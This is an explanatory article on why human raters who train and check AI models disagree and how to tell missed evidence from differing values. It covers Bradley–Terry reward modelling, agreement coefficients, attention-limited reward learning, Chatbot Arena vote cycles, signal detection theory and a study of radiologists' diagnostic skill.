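# Rater disagreement in AI oversight: telling missed evidence from differing values

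## What a split verdict can mean

Rater disagreement occurs when people who judge the same piece of work reach different verdicts. It matters in artificial intelligence because developers rely on human verdicts both to train language models and to check them. When raters' verdicts, or labels, on an item conflict, one rater may have overlooked something that another noticed, or both may have taken in the same content and cared about different parts of it. A second look can settle the first kind of conflict but not the second, where somebody has to decide whose judgment counts.

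### How labels train a model

The best-known use of labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that made ChatGPT possible. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its outputs get high scores from the reward model.

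A rater reads a prompt with two answers and marks which is better, and often by how much. Some forms allow a tie, while others use a scale with an even number of steps, so the rater must favor one answer. Many developers buy these ratings from data vendors, who deliver them in weekly batches. Lambert's example of a smaller contract costs about $500,000.

Few companies publish the results, but the chipmaker Nvidia does. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia built a set of more than 40,000 comparisons with over 6,400 raters. Three to five raters judged each pair of answers independently and justified their choice in a sentence or two. They used a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero.

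A reward model usually learns from such comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two outputs' scores into the probability that a rater prefers one of them. If answers A and B have the scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Under the formula, two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being picked. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The training penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's choice, so training pushes the scores towards values that make the recorded choices likely. If two of three raters pick A, the best fit for that pair of answers alone is a lead of 0.69 points for A, which gives A a two-thirds chance of being picked, whatever the third rater's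 reason for dissenting.

### Three raters and one dose

Suppose someone asks how to get through a weekend with severe back pain. Answer A is blunt and practical, but near the end it recommends an unsafe daily dose of a painkiller. Answer B is duller and hedges a lot, but it recommends no unsafe dose. Three raters compare the answers. Ines reads only the first half of A, likes it, and picks A without seeing the dose. Paul reads to the end, sees the dose, and picks B. Ruth also sees the dose and knows it is risky, but she picks A because she thinks adults deserve frank answers and can weigh a risk for themselves.

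A wins by two votes to one. Ines and Ruth voted the same way for almost entirely different reasons, and if Ines had read on, she might have joined Paul and reversed the result. Her behaviour is fairly ordinary. Lambert lists "prefix bias", in which the beginning of an answer disproportionately influences the preference, among the known biases of preference data.

Nvidia's team keeps the three labels for each pair that agree most closely, and discards the pair if those three span more than two points. If Ines gives −2, Ruth −1 and Paul 3, the labels span five points, so the team discards the pair and the model learns nothing from it about the dose. The result could be worse with five raters. If two more people skim the answers and score them as Ines did, the team drops Paul's label as an outlier, and the pair goes into training as a clear preference for the answer with the unsafe dose.

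Wang and colleagues explain the exclusion rule by saying that a large disagreement suggests either that the task is too subjective or that raters missed important aspects. The rule treats these two different causes the same way.

### What an agreement coefficient measures

Researchers usually sum up the disagreement in a whole dataset with a single number. The percentage of matching labels is a poor choice when raters are looking for something rare. Artstein describes a search for passages about the renaming of genes, which made up about 200 of the roughly 19,000 words and symbols in the source. If two raters each marked 200 with none in common, they would still agree on 98% of the text.

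Agreement coefficients correct for this by asking how much better the raters did than chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines the coefficient that bears his name as

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the disagreement observed within items and Dₑ is the disagreement to expect if the labels had nothing to do with the items. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In one of his examples two observers label ten items with 0 or 1 and agree on six of them, which sounds passable. But 14 of their 20 labels are zeros, and random pairing of those 20 labels would produce disagreement 44% of the time. The observed rate is 40%. Alpha comes out at 0.095, barely above chance.

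Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with missing labels, and it can give large disagreements on a scale more weight than small ones. Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two raters, estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label instead of from the pooled labels.

Neither coefficient depends on the raters' reasons. The medical example contributes only the fact that one of the three pairings of raters agrees and two disagree. A high value doesn't rule out missed evidence either, because two raters who make the same mistake count as agreeing, as Passonneau and Carpenter point out in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*. They recall a project to mark names in text in which raters tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names, and so agreed in error more often than they would have if their mistakes had been independent. If Paul and Ruth had stopped reading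 where Ines did, all three would have agreed. Filtering also raises the value. Nvidia's dataset has a weighted kappa of 0.89, which Wang and colleagues credit partly to removing outlying labels and pairs with high disagreement.

### Five causes of a split

A split can come from a random slip. A rater clicks the wrong button or loses focus at the end of a long shift, and would probably answer differently on another day. A split can also come from missed evidence, as with Ines, or from a difference in values, as between Paul and Ruth.

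An unclear task is a fourth cause. If the guidelines don't specify whether "better" means safer or more useful to the person asking, Paul and Ruth may be answering different questions. Clearer guidelines would then help, up to a point. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell the story of UCLA researchers who worked so hard for agreement on the violence in television shows that *America's Funniest Home Videos* landed in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The coders had agreed on a classification that few viewers would have accepted.

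Finally, a rater may have no settled opinion. She reads both answers in full, finds little to choose between them, and picks one because the form requires it. Asking raters how sure they are helps identify these cases. Alaçam, Hoeken and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Subjectivity and Uncertainty for Hate Speech Annotation and Modeling using Gaze*, used ratings from 43 people who had judged how hateful 90 German sentences about women were, and then how confident they were in each judgment. Among the ratings furthest from the other raters' average, 881 came with high confidence and 570 with low. The first group looks like firm personal opinion, and the second probably includes some guessing. Confidence ratings do little to expose missed evidence, though. Ines is quite sure about an answer she has half read, and if she had been the dissenter, this scheme would have counted her label as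 a firm opinion.

Another way to sort the causes is by where they arise. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, trace disagreement to the rater, the item or the set of available labels, and warn against mistaking poor work by raters for ambiguity in the item, or the reverse. Missed evidence is hard to place in this scheme because it depends on both the rater and the item. Ines's reading habits matter, but so does the position of the dose, since Ines would have caught it if it had been in the first line of the answer.

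### Defining missed evidence

Whether a split verdict reflects missed evidence or differing values depends on whether the raters would still disagree if they had all taken in the same content. A decisive passage is a part of the item that would change a rater's verdict if the rater noticed and understood it. Missed evidence is a decisive passage that the rater did not look at, or looked at without taking in. A value difference is a disagreement that remains when the raters have taken in the same evidence and understand the task the same way.

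By this definition, Paul and Ruth differ in values, provided they interpret the guidelines the same way. Ines is harder to classify, even for someone who knows that she never saw the dose. If seeing it would make her switch to B, her disagreement with Paul comes from missed evidence. If she would keep her verdict, as Ruth did, the disagreement comes from a difference in values, even though she skipped the passage. Skipping text is common and often harmless, and it counts as missed evidence only when the skipped text would have changed the verdict. The natural way to find out is to show Ines the passage and ask again, although drawing her attention to it can itself sway her.

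The definition is harder to apply when a rater lacks the knowledge to understand what she sees. A fourth rater might read the dose and be able to repeat it from memory, but have no idea that it is unsafe. She looked at the decisive passage without taking it in, so the definition groups her with Ines. One sentence from a pharmacist would probably correct her, but it would add information that the answer did not contain. In other cases, a rater may need years of training, for example to spot the flaw in an advanced proof, and "what this rater would say if she understood it" then describes a different person. It is more accurate to call such a rater unqualified for the item. Nvidia's team addresses the problem at recruitment by requiring a relevant degree for science questions and software engineering work experience for code.

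A rater's values can also affect what she reads. Ines may have stopped early because she already liked the blunt tone, in which case her taste helps explain what she missed. The counterfactual still has an answer, since it concerns what she would choose after reading everything, but in this case she both overlooked the dose and has different priorities. A smaller complication is that, on a rating scale, Ines might move only from −2 to −1 after seeing the dose, which would resolve just part of the disagreement.

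### From noise to human label variation

For a long time, researchers mostly treated disagreement as error around one true answer. The classic statement of this view is *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which estimates how often each observer makes mistakes in compiling patient records when nobody knows the patient's true response. The method starts with a guess at the true answers, estimates how often each observer departs from them, uses those error rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stabilize.

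The result can go against the majority. In a worked example by Passonneau and Carpenter, two of three raters put an item in category 1, but the model gives that category a probability of 11%. The probability is low because 20% of items belong in category 1, the two raters who chose it mislabel 40% and 30% of category 2 items as category 1, and the third rater is the most accurate.

A model of this kind might favor Paul's answer if he has a good record. But it assumes that every item has one true category, so if B is the true answer, it counts Ruth's considered judgment as a mistake. It also gives each rater fixed error rates, whereas Ines may be reliable on short answers and unreliable on long ones. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) adds effects for the individual item, including its difficulty. That comes closer, but a difficulty score does not separate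 comparisons that *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) calls "hard because close" from those it calls "hard because hidden".

The opposing view grew out of work on language, where many questions have more than one defensible answer. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between labels and argued that majority votes throw away useful information. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, go further and argue that developers should preserve this variation for its own sake, as an expression of the plurality of human values. They cite Zhang and colleagues, who found disagreement in over 30% of the examples in two preference datasets and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error. Lambert still lists whether to treat disagreement as noise or signal among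 the field's open questions.

Writers on the variation side accept that people make mistakes. Plank's definition assumes that raters usually give their best judgment, and it treats "attention slips" as errors. Kraus and Kroll likewise class lapses of attention as noise. Plank adds that telling errors from signal is largely overlooked.

Ines's label doesn't fit well as either random noise or variation worth keeping. If it were random noise, adding raters would average it out, but people who stop reading early tend to miss the same late passages, so ten more raters like her would only make the majority for A look more reliable. Keeping it as meaningful variation would record a tolerance for the dose that she never expressed. Calling it an error is more accurate, although she gave her honest best judgment of the part she read. Removing it would require knowing where she stopped reading, and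 the label doesn't show that, because it records the same preference for A as Ruth's.

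## Why votes alone cannot reveal the cause

A developer who distrusts a two-to-one vote can collect more votes to check whether the lead was luck, but more votes won't show why the raters disagree. If 550 out of 1,000 raters prefer one answer to another, the lead is unlikely to be luck. But the same 55% can come from raters who read everything and saw little difference in quality, from raters who mostly overlooked a serious fault, or from two groups that want opposite things. A larger sample would only measure the percentage more precisely.

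### What the Bradley–Terry model assumes

The Bradley–Terry model works well for sports leagues, where each team plays many matches. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that it also suits Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote between answers from two language models. They cite a ranking of 130 models based on more than 1.7 million votes. A reward model has much less data about each answer, because raters usually compare each answer only once. It has to estimate the answer's score from the text and from votes on other answers.

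Sun and colleagues also note that a developer who applies the formula to human raters assumes that every answer has one true value, that each rater perceives this value with a personal error and picks whichever answer looks better to her, and that the gap between her errors on the two answers follows the same bell-shaped distribution for every pair. Under these assumptions, the difference in true value equals the natural logarithm of the odds of the vote, or log odds. A 55% vote has odds of 55 to 45, or 1.22, and log odds of 0.2. A 50% vote has log odds of 0, and a 98% vote has log odds of about 4.

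Ines stopped reading before she reached the unsafe dose. Her mistake violates the assumption about errors because it depends on where the dose appears in that particular answer.

### Attention as a multiplier

Wenqian Xing of Stanford University adds attention to the formula in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, which appeared in July 2026. The log odds that a rater picks A over B become

log odds = η + β × Δ.

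Here Δ is how much better A is than the other answer by the developer's intended standard, once a rater has taken in everything relevant. The attention multiplier β is how strongly Δ affects the verdict, and when β = 0, Δ has no effect. The default tendency η covers whatever else pushes the rater towards A, such as its position on the screen or its format. When η = 0 and β = 1, the formula is the standard Bradley–Terry model.

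The multiplier comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people gather information only as far as it is worthwhile. Suppose a rater gains from choosing well but loses κ for each unit of information she takes in. Xing finds the choice probabilities that maximize her expected gain minus that loss. The solution has the form above, with β equal to 1/κ and a default that reflects how often she picks A overall. If κ becomes twenty times as large, the same difference moves her one-twentieth as much. The derivation applies only to one particular state of the evidence, and Xing adopts the general formula as a simplification motivated by the theory. The multiplier also combines attention, effort and skill, so a rater who reads the dose without knowing that it is unsafe would have a low multiplier too.

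A comparison is "hard because close" when Δ is small, and "hard because hidden" when Δ is large but β is near zero.

### Three routes to the same vote

With no default tendency, each of these situations produces a 55% vote for the leading answer:

| Situation | Real difference | Attention multiplier | Log odds for each rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close call | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Hidden fault | 4 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
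| Two camps | +3 for 55.5% of raters, −3 for 44.5% | 1 | +3 or −3 |

In the close call, the raters notice every difference between the answers, but the differences are small. In the hidden fault, one answer is far better and 98% of fully attentive raters would pick it, but the raters notice only a twentieth of the difference. In the two camps, 95.3% of the larger group and 4.7% of the smaller group vote for the leading answer, which again gives it 55% of the total vote.

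Xing's model has a single intended reward, so it cannot represent Ruth, who saw the dose and still preferred the frank answer. The two camps extend the model to include raters like her. In the close call, a developer can use either answer, but in the other two situations the choice matters a great deal.

A default tendency can lead most raters to choose the worse answer. Suppose the painkiller answer with the unsafe dose is worse by 4 points, raters have an attention multiplier of 0.1, and the answer's blunt tone gives it a default advantage of 0.6. The log odds of choosing it are 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so 55% of raters choose the dangerous answer. If the multiplier rises to 0.2, the log odds fall to −0.2 and 55% choose the safe one.

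### Why no analysis of the votes can separate them

Xing proves that comparison votes cannot separately identify the real difference, the attention multiplier, and the default tendency. For any answer scores and any nonnegative multipliers, one can set each pair's default to the observed log odds minus the multiplier times the score difference. The formula then reproduces every vote share exactly. Each pair has three unknowns but only one observed number, so neither a larger neural network nor more votes of the same kind will help.

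If we rule out default tendencies, the majority favors the better answer in every pair, but we still can't tell how much better it is. A 55% vote fits a real difference of 0.2 with a multiplier of 1, a difference of 1 with a multiplier of 0.2, or a difference of 4 with a multiplier of 0.05.

Raters with no preference add another explanation. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) study anonymous votes in which raters must pick a side and those with no preference toss a coin. By their formula, if 55% of votes go to one side, as many as 90% of the raters could be tossing coins, with the other 10% all on that side. They prove that when two explanations predict the same votes, any test that uses only those votes will be wrong at least half the time under one of them. In their model, asking the same rater twice and allowing "no preference" as a reply supply the missing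 information, although Ines might well skip the same passage both times.

A developer who knew the attention multiplier could undo its effect, converting a 55% vote at a multiplier of 0.05 back into a difference of 4. Since the multiplier can't be worked out from the votes alone, some researchers estimate it from other information. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, proposes adjusting the Bradley–Terry model for how well a rater's feedback is likely to match her true preferences. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) use a language model to estimate how likely it is that a cognitive bias, such as fixing on the first diagnosis that comes to mind, influenced each label, and they give suspect labels less weight. In their main tests, three out of four labels favored the biased answer, but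 the method still produced models that favored the unbiased answer more often than standard training did. However, the labels came from test questions with known biases, and the researchers set the proportion of biased labels themselves. For a fault like the unsafe dose, the method would work only if the judging model detected what the rater had missed.

### How many labels inattention costs

Even under generous assumptions, low attention makes labels very inefficient. Suppose there is no default tendency, and a statistician knows both the multiplier and the size of the difference, but not which answer is better. To keep the chance of picking the wrong answer at or below m, the number of labels n must satisfy

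n ≥ 4(1 − 2m)² / (β × Δ)².

Xing derives this by comparing the probabilities of a single vote under the two possibilities, "A is better" and "B is better". When β × Δ is small, these probabilities are nearly the same. Their Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of distance between probability distributions, is at most (β × Δ)²/2. The divergences of independent votes add up, and Pinsker's inequality implies that the total must reach 2(1 − 2m)² before the error rate can fall to m.

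For the hidden fault, β × Δ is 0.2. At a 5% error rate, the formula gives a minimum of about 81 labels, but a simple majority vote would need roughly 270 to be right 95% of the time. Doubling attention cuts the minimum to about 20 and the majority vote's requirement to about 70. A single rater with full attention would choose correctly 98% of the time. Nvidia collects three to five labels per pair, which is more than many developers do.

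The close call also has a product of 0.2 and needs as many labels, but a mistake there does little harm because the losing answer is almost as good.

The same mathematics undermines the common practice of saving on labels by buying more votes for near-even pairs, where each vote is most informative under Bradley–Terry. In Xing's model, the information a label carries about the real difference is proportional to the square of the multiplier. When the multiplier is 0.05, a label carries 1/400 of the information that a fully attentive rater would provide at the same vote share, so a developer could spend a lot on near-even pairs and learn almost nothing about the hidden faults among them.

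### How fitting scores can reverse a ranking

Uneven attention can also distort the order of the scores. In Xing's example, three answers to one prompt, A, B and C, have real values of 2, 1 and 0. The table uses one set of numbers that fits the example, with no default tendency and the same number of votes on each pair.

| Comparison | Real difference | Attention multiplier | Log odds | Actual vote | Vote that the fitted scores predict |
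|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 48.4% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 56.6% |
| B over C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62.2% | 58.2% |

In every pair, the majority picks the better answer. Yet the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.33 for B, 0.27 for A and 0 for C, which ranks B first. Raters easily see that B beats C, but they hardly notice A's larger advantage over C. Their votes put B ahead of C by 0.5 and A ahead of C by only 0.1. Scores that matched both gaps would put A behind B by 0.4, but the votes put A ahead of B by 0.1. No set of scores can match all three gaps, so the best fit is a compromise that ranks B slightly above A.

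A simple way to check for this kind of conflict is to add the log odds around a loop (A over B, B over C, C over A). If log odds are differences between scores, the total must be zero, because each score appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Here the total is 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.5, so no set of scores can reproduce the votes. Xing shows that when log odds are small, Bradley–Terry training approximates a least-squares fit to them, with more weight on the pairs that raters compare more often. The developer's choice of pairs can therefore change the ranking. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee and colleagues, 2026) describes the general case, in which training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the actual preference probabilities, again by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

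### What a reward model learns from a mixed crowd

Differences in values can distort scores in the same way. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' labels but isn't an input to the reward model. A rater's values, her income and how far she read all fit this definition.

They prove that when raters compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks items by a voting rule called the Borda count, which here is an item's average chance of beating the other items. This happens because training matches each item's predicted overall win rate to the observed one, and a higher reward score always means a higher predicted win rate. The rule also explains the reversal above. B wins 54.9% of its comparisons on average because it easily beats C, while A wins 52.5%.

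The Borda count ignores how much each rater cares. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less. Suppose 80% of customers each lose 1 point of benefit from seeing the information and the other 20% each gain 10. The average gain is 1.2 points, but customers vote four to one against mentioning the grant. The researchers prove that no method can always rank options correctly by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it receives.

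The researchers then tested a real mixture, Anthropic's public preference dataset, which combines labels from raters who judged helpfulness with labels from raters who judged harmlessness. They used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often a reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The rate was 52% after training on the helpfulness labels, 4% on the harmlessness labels and 25% on both.

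One proposed remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores. The text of the answers explained 53% of the variation in scores on the combined data, compared with 89% and 77% on the two halves. This drop revealed the mixture without any record of which instruction each rater had followed. Ranking answers by the low end of their ranges cut the rate of harmful choices to 13% in the better of two versions, with a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

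However, we can't tell from a wide range what caused it. Half the raters may have overlooked a fault, or half may have noticed it and not minded. If nearly everyone overlooks the fault, the range may stay narrow, and the pessimistic score then gives little protection. The width also depends on assumptions about the shape of the distribution. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that no estimator in a broad class that includes maximum likelihood can reliably recover how much preferences vary across raters without information about who gave which label.

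### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing looked for the inconsistency around loops in real votes from Chatbot Arena. Xing started with 57,477 comparisons between 64 language models, then dropped ties, which made up 31%, and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes. From what remained, Xing kept the largest connected group, which had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

Even if every model had a single true score, chance would make the votes somewhat inconsistent. To find out how much, Xing fitted Bradley–Terry scores and simulated 2,000 sets of votes from them. Xing measured the cyclic share, which is the share of the variation in log odds that no set of scores can reproduce. It averaged 2.5% in the simulations and was 4.2% in the real votes. An excess that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time (p = 0.008).

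The result is good evidence that a single list of scores doesn't fully describe these votes, although the misfit is small. It doesn't prove that limited attention is the reason, because the data pool many people and many prompts, and pooling can create cycles on its own. Suppose three equally large groups read everything with perfect care. One ranks the models A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Their differences in taste alone produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one.

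A breakdown by subject gives the attention explanation only weak support. The excess was largest for coding prompts, where the cyclic share was 8.1% against an expected 4.5%, but there were fewer votes in this group and the difference could be chance (p = 0.088). Mathematical prompts showed no excess, which fits the explanation poorly because checking mathematics also takes effort. The overall result also weakens to p = 0.06 if ties count as half a win for each side. The platform chose which models to pair, so other pairings might have given a different figure.

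### What response times and gaze add

To test whether other measurements could help, Xing reanalyzed an experiment in which the right answers were known. In *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making*, Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017) showed 25 people two slanted lines at a time and asked which was closer to a target angle. Each person made 1,344 choices over four days, taking as long as they liked, while a camera tracked their eyes. Participants earned a dollar for each correct answer in a random sample of their choices.

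In Xing's analysis of 31,854 choices, the most responsive participant reacted six times as strongly as the least responsive to the same difference in angle. A choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which line was closer and by how much, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference alone. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, which is still small but 350 times as much. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the lines were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

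In the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of such decisions, a person accumulates noisy evidence until the balance reaches one of two boundaries. A stronger preference reaches a boundary sooner. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, explain that this model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model if one ignores response times. The probability of each vote then depends only on preference strength multiplied by boundary height, and response times help separate the two.

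Response times could therefore distinguish the two camps from the close call. If everyone uses the same boundary, raters with preferences of +3 or −3 should decide about 40% faster on average than raters with a preference of 0.2. The hidden fault is harder to detect. A rater who rushes has a low boundary, and her speed may reveal that. But the answers seem close to a patient rater who never notices the dose, so she should take as long as someone for whom they really are close. The line experiment can't test this case because both lines were in plain view.

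Echenique and colleagues use response times to estimate the average preference of a group with differing preferences when each anonymous rater votes only once. In data from 98 people who chose between a smaller payment now and a larger one later, their estimate matched the true average slightly better than an estimate from choices alone (about 0.998 versus 0.993, where 1 is a perfect match). The method assumes that all raters share the same boundary (the amount of evidence they need before choosing), and standard preference datasets don't record response times. An average of what raters perceived would also leave out a fault that most of them missed.

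Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note in *ResponseRank* that response times also depend on the rater's usual pace and the complexity of the task. Their method therefore compares times only within similar groups, such as the labels of a single rater. In tests with simulated response times, it matched the accuracy of ordinary Bradley–Terry training using 61% to 83% of the data.

In the line experiment, for a given difference in angle, each extra second that a person spent looking at one line rather than the other went with a 0.91 rise in the log odds of choosing it, about as much as making that line one step better. People may simply look longer at what they are about to choose, so Tavares and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 20 people, to test whether looking also influences the choice. The lines disappeared once a participant had looked at one of them, picked at random, for at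 least 0.8 seconds and at the other for at least 0.2. This led people to look longer at the randomly picked line, and their choices shifted towards it. So looking at something can influence a judgment as well as inform it. For a rater like Ines, though, a gaze record could show whether her eyes ever reached the line with the dose.

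## Separating perception from thresholds when the right answer is known

Votes on a pair of answers give a developer only one number, which has too many possible explanations. If the developer already knows which items are faulty, they can measure two rates for each rater. The hit rate is the share of faulty items the rater reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items the rater wrongly reports. The developer can use these rates to estimate how well the rater tells faulty items from sound ones and, separately, how much evidence the rater requires before reporting a fault.

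### Signal detection theory

The standard method, signal detection theory, assumes that every item leaves a rater with some degree of suspicion. Faulty items arouse more suspicion on average, but some sound items look bad and some faulty ones look fine, so the two groups overlap. The rater reports a fault whenever her suspicion passes a certain level, her threshold. In the simplest version, suspicion follows one bell curve for sound items and a second, equally wide one for faulty items. Her sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. Her threshold, c, is its distance above the midpoint between the peaks. Both follow from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

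d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) = 0, z(84%) ≈ 1, z(16%) ≈ −1 and z(2.3%) ≈ −2. A rater with a high c reports only strong suspicions, while a rater with a negative c also reports weak ones.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla check the same large set of answers, half of them faulty.

| Rater | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Correct verdicts |
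|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 | 84% |
| Ben | 50% | 2.3% | 2 | 1 | 74% |
| Carla | 50% | 16% | 1 | 0.5 | 67% |

Anna and Ben are equally sensitive and differ only in threshold. If Ben lowered his by one standard deviation, he would get Anna's results. Carla catches as many faults as Ben but raises seven times as many false alarms, and no change of threshold would give her Anna's or Ben's results.

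The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this by plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. Its equation is H = Φ(z(F) + d′), where Φ is the inverse of z. Anna and Ben are at different points on the curve for d′ = 2. Carla is on the lower curve for d′ = 1, where she would have a false-alarm rate of 50% if she matched Anna's 84% hit rate.

The share of correct verdicts doesn't distinguish poor perception from a badly placed threshold. By that measure, Ben is closer to Carla than to Anna, although he needs a different threshold and Carla needs better information. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly criticizes research on people who work with AI advice for often measuring accuracy and missing shifts in threshold.

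The match between Anna and Ben does depend on the two bell curves being equally wide. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, tested this with 31 airport security officers, who searched images of bags under normal instructions and again under instructions to report more readily. Only the threshold should have moved, but d′ fell as well. A likely reason is that some prohibited items are much easier to spot than others, which widens the curve for bags that contain one. The researchers recommend also calculating

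dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)],

where s is the width of the target-absent curve divided by the width of the target-present curve. They suggest s = 0.5 for baggage images. With that value Anna scores 1.9 and Ben only 1.3, so Ben would be less sensitive after all. A developer can check by asking raters how confident they are, because each confidence level acts as a separate threshold and adds a point to the rater's curve.

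### Pneumonia on 4.7 million X-rays

Outside the laboratory, experts don't all judge the same set of pre-checked cases. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, addressed this problem for pneumonia. They started with 5.5 million chest X-rays that emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration ordered between 1999 and 2015, and after exclusions analyzed about 4.7 million, read by 3,199 radiologists.

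An X-ray usually goes to whichever radiologist is on call, so among patients who arrive at the same place at a similar time, chance largely determines which radiologist reads each image. The researchers checked this using 77 variables describing the patients and the X-ray orders. These variables strongly predicted whether a patient would receive a pneumonia diagnosis, but barely predicted whether the patient's radiologist diagnosed pneumonia often.

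To find missed cases, the researchers looked for patients who left without a pneumonia diagnosis and received one within the next ten days. They could not observe false alarms in the same way, because once a patient has taken antibiotics it is often impossible to tell whether she ever had pneumonia. They could calculate false alarms instead, because random assignment gives every radiologist roughly the same share of patients with pneumonia, which they estimated at 5.1%. If a radiologist diagnoses 10% of patients and misses pneumonia in another 1%, she must have caught the other 4.1%, or about 80% of those who were ill. The remaining 5.9% she diagnosed are false alarms.

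The radiologists differed a lot in how often they diagnosed pneumonia and how often they missed it. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving a patient from the 10th to the 90th percentile of miss rates would raise the chance of a missed pneumonia from 0.2% to 1.8%.

If radiologists differed only in how cautious they were, they would all rank patients by their likelihood of pneumonia equally well, and the more cautious ones would diagnose patients further down the list. Each extra patient diagnosed would either have pneumonia, which would prevent one miss, or not have it, which would leave the number of misses unchanged. A hundred extra diagnoses would therefore prevent between zero and a hundred misses and could not add any.

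But radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases, with about 29 extra misses for every hundred extra diagnoses. This is probably not because their patients were sicker. In a group of 44 hospital stations where patient assignment looked closest to random, there were 34 extra misses per hundred extra diagnoses, while the patients' recorded characteristics predicted only about two. Radiologists may still differ in their preferences, but that alone cannot produce this pattern, so some must have had worse information about who was ill.

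The same logic can rank individual radiologists. *The role of diagnostic skill*, a summary of the study in Microeconomic Insights, explains that a radiologist with both a higher diagnosis rate and a higher miss rate than a colleague must be less skilled. A radiologist whose diagnosis rate is the same or lower must also be less skilled if their miss rate is higher by more than their diagnosis rate is lower.

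To estimate how much skill matters, Chan and colleagues modeled each radiologist's impression as a noisy reading of the patient's condition. The correlation between impression and condition averaged 0.85, and was 0.76 at the 10th percentile of skill and 0.93 at the 90th. On average, the radiologists acted as if a miss were 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. In a simulation, giving every radiologist the same skill reduced variation in diagnosis rates by 39% and in miss rates by 78%. Giving them all the same preferences reduced variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and had no significant effect on variation in miss rates.

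The finding that skill differs requires little more than random assignment and a reasonable record of misses. The percentages also depend on the model's bell curves and on corrections for patients who fell ill only after the X-ray. "Skill" here is broad and may include effort, since more skilled radiologists spent longer on their reports. The data also don't show whether a radiologist never looked at a shadow or looked and misread it, which would take eye tracking to determine.

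### Why a threshold does not measure values

It is tempting to treat sensitivity as the part of a rater's record that reflects missed evidence and the threshold as the part that reflects her values. The radiologists show why that fails. In the model of Chan and colleagues, the best threshold for a radiologist is

τ = [ν − √(1 − α²) × z(r / (1 + r))] / α,

where α is the correlation between her impression and the patient's condition, r is how many times worse a miss is than an unnecessary diagnosis, and ν is the point at which the condition counts as pneumonia. Take two radiologists who both set r at 6.7, with 5.1% of patients ill. One with a correlation of 0.93 should diagnose 9.5% of her patients, while one with a correlation of 0.76 should diagnose 11.8%. Their values are identical. The weaker reader knows that a patient who looks healthy to her may well be ill, so she treats more of the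 doubtful cases, and still misses more because her ranking is worse.

The relationship can also reverse. A radiologist who learned nothing from the images should diagnose nobody, because a 5.1% chance of illness is too low to justify treatment at that cost ratio.

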